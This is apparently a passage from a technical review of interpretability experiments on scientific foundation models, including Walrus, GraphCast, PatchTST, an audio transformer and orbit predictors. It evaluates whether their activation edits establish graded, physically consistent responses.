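In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) edited the activations of Walrus, a large transformer that predicts the next state of a simulation from the preceding ones. Walrus was trained on simulations of fluids, gases, chemical reactions and other systems. The researchers computed the difference between its mean last-layer activations for flows with vortices and for smooth flows. They added this direction with strength α to the activations at every position and step, then rescaled each activation to its original length.

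Subtracting the direction at strengths of 0.3, 0.5 and 1 gradually removed two vortices. Adding it to a smooth flow caused small disturbances at strengths of up to about 0.4 and well-formed vortices at 0.4 to 0.5. Walrus predicts the change from one state to the next, so an edit that merely pushed those changes towards zero would preserve a smooth starting flow. Such an edit could explain why subtraction removed vortices, but not why addition produced them.

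The images show a graded response, but Fear and colleagues did not measure it, and α is not a measure of vorticity. If the added vector is α times as long as the activation and at right angles to it, adding it and rescaling the result turns the activation by 17° at α = 0.3, 27° at 0.5 and 45° at 1, so equal increases in α don't turn the activation by equal amounts. A researcher could calculate the vorticity from the velocity that Walrus outputs at every point and plot it against α.

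They changed two other variables in the same way:

- For diffusion, they list one simulation with high diffusion and one with low, which differ by a factor of 50. Adding the direction blurred the boundary between fluids, and subtracting it sharpened the boundary.
- For speed, they compared simulations that were physically identical but sampled at different frame rates. Adding the direction made a vortex form earlier, and subtracting it delayed the vortex.

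The main images for both use only strengths of −0.1 and 0.1, so they show shifts in the expected direction.

Subtracting the vortex direction from a smooth flow (negative steering) inverted the pressure pattern instead of flattening it. This is probably because the direction included the locations of the vortices in the original simulations, and subtracting that pattern from a flow that lacks it leaves an inverted copy. Averaging the direction over all locations removed the inversion, but the vortices were smaller and less well formed, even at α = 0.7.

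The vortex tests used simulations with the same physical settings as some of those used to compute the direction, so they are weak evidence that it works on unfamiliar flows. Transfers to other systems are better evidence that it generalizes. The averaged direction increased rotation at shock fronts in a gas, and turned moving spots into spirals in a simulated chemical reaction, where fluid vortices don't exist. The direction may therefore represent rotation in general, or rotating patterns in the output. Fear and colleagues leave open whether Walrus simulates consistent physics after an edit or only makes the output look more like a vortex. They also found that flows far from forming a vortex needed a higher α, which distorted the velocity and pressure fields.

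*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) used a similar edit on models that generate video. It pushed activations towards a rightward direction in videos where a ball would otherwise roll left, and counted how often the ball rolled right. A leftward push, used as a control, never made the ball roll right. Counting reversals doesn't show how the ball's velocity depends on the size of the push.

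### Storms in GraphCast

The GraphCast experiment on Hurricane Ida comes closer to a response curve, because MacMillan and Ouellette measured the storm's maximum wind speed and minimum pressure at each intervention strength. They found the cyclone feature with a sparse autoencoder at the eighth of GraphCast's 16 layers. The feature scored 0.48 out of a perfect 1 at identifying cyclones, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron.

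They applied the seven factors (0.5, 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05, 1.1 and 1.5) at each of 40 forecast steps, which covered ten days. They also kept the part of the activation that the autoencoder could not reconstruct, so a factor of 1 left the forecast unchanged. They tested no factor between 1.1 and 1.5, so it is unknown where in that range runaway growth begins. The runaway growth may come from feedback, since a stronger storm could activate the feature more at the next step, and the edit would then amplify it again.

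A multiplier also can't set the feature to a chosen value. Where the feature is inactive, multiplying it by 1.5 still gives zero, so this edit can strengthen an existing storm but not create one.

To check the forecasts, they tested whether the altered storms obeyed physical laws. Around the eye of a cyclone, the pressure gradient roughly balances the forces from the circling wind:

g × (slope of the pressure surface) = v²/r + fv

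where g is the acceleration due to gravity, v is the wind speed, r is the distance from the eye and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 50 km from the eye and the latitude of the Gulf of Mexico, a wind of 50 m/s needs a right-hand side of about 0.054 m/s². Raising the wind by 10% raises this to 0.064, so the pressure surface must become 20% steeper. An edit that strengthened only the wind would fail the test.

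For intermediate factors, the altered storms kept this balance and largely conserved mass. This is good evidence that GraphCast's output remained physically consistent, but weaker evidence that the feature itself represents a whole cyclone, because later layers may restore the balance after an edit disturbs it. MacMillan and Ouellette leave this question open.

Another GraphCast feature tracked the extent of Arctic sea ice, which is not among the model's inputs, but the study did not intervene on that feature. In a model of air pollution, *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) tested ten features only by setting each to zero, which gives one point on each feature's response curve.

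Gu and Last measured whether amplifying GraphCast features improved forecasts of seven storms. With the best amplification factor for each storm, the convection feature reduced the pressure error by a median of 51% and a vorticity feature by 42%. Choosing that factor requires knowing what the storm did, and the result can't be worse than the original forecast if a factor of 1 is among the options. The reductions therefore show that the features affect storm strength, but they don't measure how much a fixed edit would improve new forecasts. Features tied to GraphCast's computational grid also mattered for accuracy despite having no clear physical meaning, so a large effect is not evidence that a feature represents a physical quantity.

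### Cutting a series into segments

The way time-series models divide their data limits what an intervention can isolate. PatchTST, a forecasting transformer, cuts a series into pieces of 16 consecutive values and turns each piece into one token. These pieces are called patches in PatchTST, but this report uses *segments* to avoid confusion with activation patching.

Suppose a segment contains the values 1, 3, 1, 3, with mean 2 and variance 1. Patching in the token activation for 2, 6, 2, 6 would raise both the variance and the mean to 4. Patching from 0, 4, 0, 4 instead would keep the mean at 2 and raise the variance to 4, but it would also raise the average squared step between neighbouring values from 4 to 16. Segments also overlap in the standard version, so editing one token can leave the old values in its neighbour.

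If each token holds a single value, it has no variance of its own. Attention has to bring several values together before any one activation can represent their variance. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, measured the effect of this choice on eight datasets. They trained linear probes for variance and two related properties, and recorded how much attention and the feed-forward network (FFN) in the first layer each improved the probes' accuracy:

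| Values per token | Gain from attention | Gain from the FFN |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.4 points | 20.4 points |
| 1 | 10.9 points | 2.3 points |

On the four datasets where Kim and Kim tried tokens of two values each, the FFN again added 13 to 31 points. These figures show where a property becomes readable but don't establish where the forecast uses it. When they set components to zero in the single-value model, removing the FFN also hurt the forecast more than removing attention did on all four datasets tested. On one, removing the FFN raised the forecast error by 41%, compared with 6% for attention.

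They also ran an activation patching test, in which they shuffled 16-step chunks of the input in time and then restored one component's output from the original run. Restoring attention helped most on the datasets where they had also found a contribution from attention with probes. Restoring the FFN usually helped more, but its restored output already includes the effect of undisturbed attention, so the comparison favours the FFN. Shuffling whole chunks doesn't change the variance within each chunk, so the test can't show whether the forecast uses variance.

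Setting attention to zero in the trained 16-value model raised the average error by 14.4%. Training the model without attention raised it by 2.0%, so much of the 14.4% increase may come from feeding later layers unfamiliar activations. An attempt to erase individual properties removed 33% to 94% of the activation's dimensions and was inconclusive. None of these experiments set a continuous variable, so none produced a response curve.

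A researcher measuring how PatchTST's forecast responds to the size of the swings in its input would need to allow for the model's normalisation. PatchTST rescales every input series to the same mean and variance, then reverses this at the output. Doubling the swings in a whole series therefore doubles the swings in the forecast, whatever the network has learned. The response would be a perfect straight line and would not show what the layers in between do.

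Two other time-series studies intervene on quantities that could be continuous. *time2time* (2025) replaces the mean and standard deviation of a model's activations over time with those from another series, so it can set them only to values that some series produces. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) patches activations between waves of two frequencies. Its "dose–response" curve varies the number of directions patched, not the frequency.

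### A vacuum cleaner and rain

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) trained an image transformer to classify sound recordings from their spectrograms, which are images that show the energy at each frequency over time. It reached 88% accuracy. They then patched the first feed-forward block's output for a recording of a vacuum cleaner into a run on a recording of rain. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the model's answer changed. Patching the second or third block instead had the same effect.

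This experiment swaps between two classes in one pair of recordings. It shows that early blocks carry information that distinguishes the sounds, but not whether that information is pitch, loudness or rhythm. A researcher could run a graded test by mixing the two recordings in several proportions, patching from each mixture, and plotting the score. Each mixture would still be a plausible sound, since rain and a vacuum cleaner can be heard at the same time.

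### Accurate orbits without the right law

A network can also predict a physical system accurately without using the law a physicist would expect. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained a transformer that predicted planetary orbits well, then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. The predicted forces implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, which changed with the part of the data used.

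Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to the inputs. The earlier model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as an unrelated token, so it had to learn which positions were close together. They trained new networks on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use. This table shows how well linear probes could read two kinds of quantity, where 1 is perfect:

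| Positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

They conclude that the first network computes forces, as in Newton's mechanics, while the second fits an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler did. But the evidence comes only from probes. A network that predicts the next position and still holds the last two contains the force anyway, because for a planet of mass 1

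force ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

An intervention could test whether the network uses its internal representation of force. In the study's units, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 experiences a force of 1, and the time step Δt is 0.2. If the network uses the represented force, doubling it for one step should move the next position a further 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 towards the sun.

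Changing the input could also separate the two explanations. Suppose a push raises that planet's speed from 1 to 1.1, which by Newton's law lengthens its orbital period from 6.3 to 8.9. Soon after the push, a network that sees two positions still receives an input inside the support of its training data, because an undisturbed planet could have produced the same pair. A network that sees 100 positions receives a path with a kink, which is outside the support because no training path had one. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) uses a related design, with pairs of planetary test sets that differ in one parameter and share all other random choices.

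The network with 100 positions made smaller errors on ordinary orbits, especially far ahead, because fitting a whole path is less sensitive to noise. Its ellipse can describe the path of an undisturbed planet but doesn't show how a push would change that path. Choosing a network by its accuracy on ordinary orbits would therefore have favoured the wrong one for predicting the effect of a push.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue in *From Observation to Insight* that this gap between prediction and explanation is common in scientific models. They also cite single-cell models, whose attention patterns reflect which genes are active together rather than which genes control others. These models predicted the effects of perturbing a cell no better than simpler methods did. Posner et al. argue that interpretability research explains the model rather than the world, and that developers therefore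 need to encourage explanatory structure during training.

Restricting the history available to the orbit networks changed what the probes could read, which supports the point about training. *The Objective Decides* (2026) likewise uses patching to test whether networks use the conserved quantities they encode, such as energy, and finds that this depends on the training objective. But Posner and colleagues don't show that the gap is universal, and GraphCast's altered storms kept several physical balances. To test for the gap in a particular network, researchers can intervene on the quantity in the law and compare the network's response with the law's prediction.

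### Ranges and checks compared

| Study | Variable | Range tried | Check on support | Check on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Time step and frequency | Random changes of increasing size | How well generated activations match natural ones | Error by size of change, not by value |
| Fear and colleagues | Vorticity, diffusion and speed | Strengths from −1 to 0.7 | Inspection of output images | None |
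| MacMillan and Ouellette | Activity of a cyclone feature | Seven factors from 0.5 to 1.5 | Physical balances in the forecast | Several storms, with details for one |
| Kim and Kim | None, only whole components | Restored or set to zero | Retraining without attention | Eight datasets, but no range of values |
| Cirillo and colleagues | Class of sound | One pair | Both recordings are real | None |
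| Liu and colleagues | Force and shape of orbit | No interventions | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The radar study by Chen and colleagues did more on both counts, because it scored a response against a known law and based its range on the training data. Of the studies in the table, MacMillan and Ouellette's has the most informative check on realism, but the check applies to the forecast, not the edited activation. A storm can obey the laws of physics even if the edit produced it through a pathway that GraphCast doesn't normally use.
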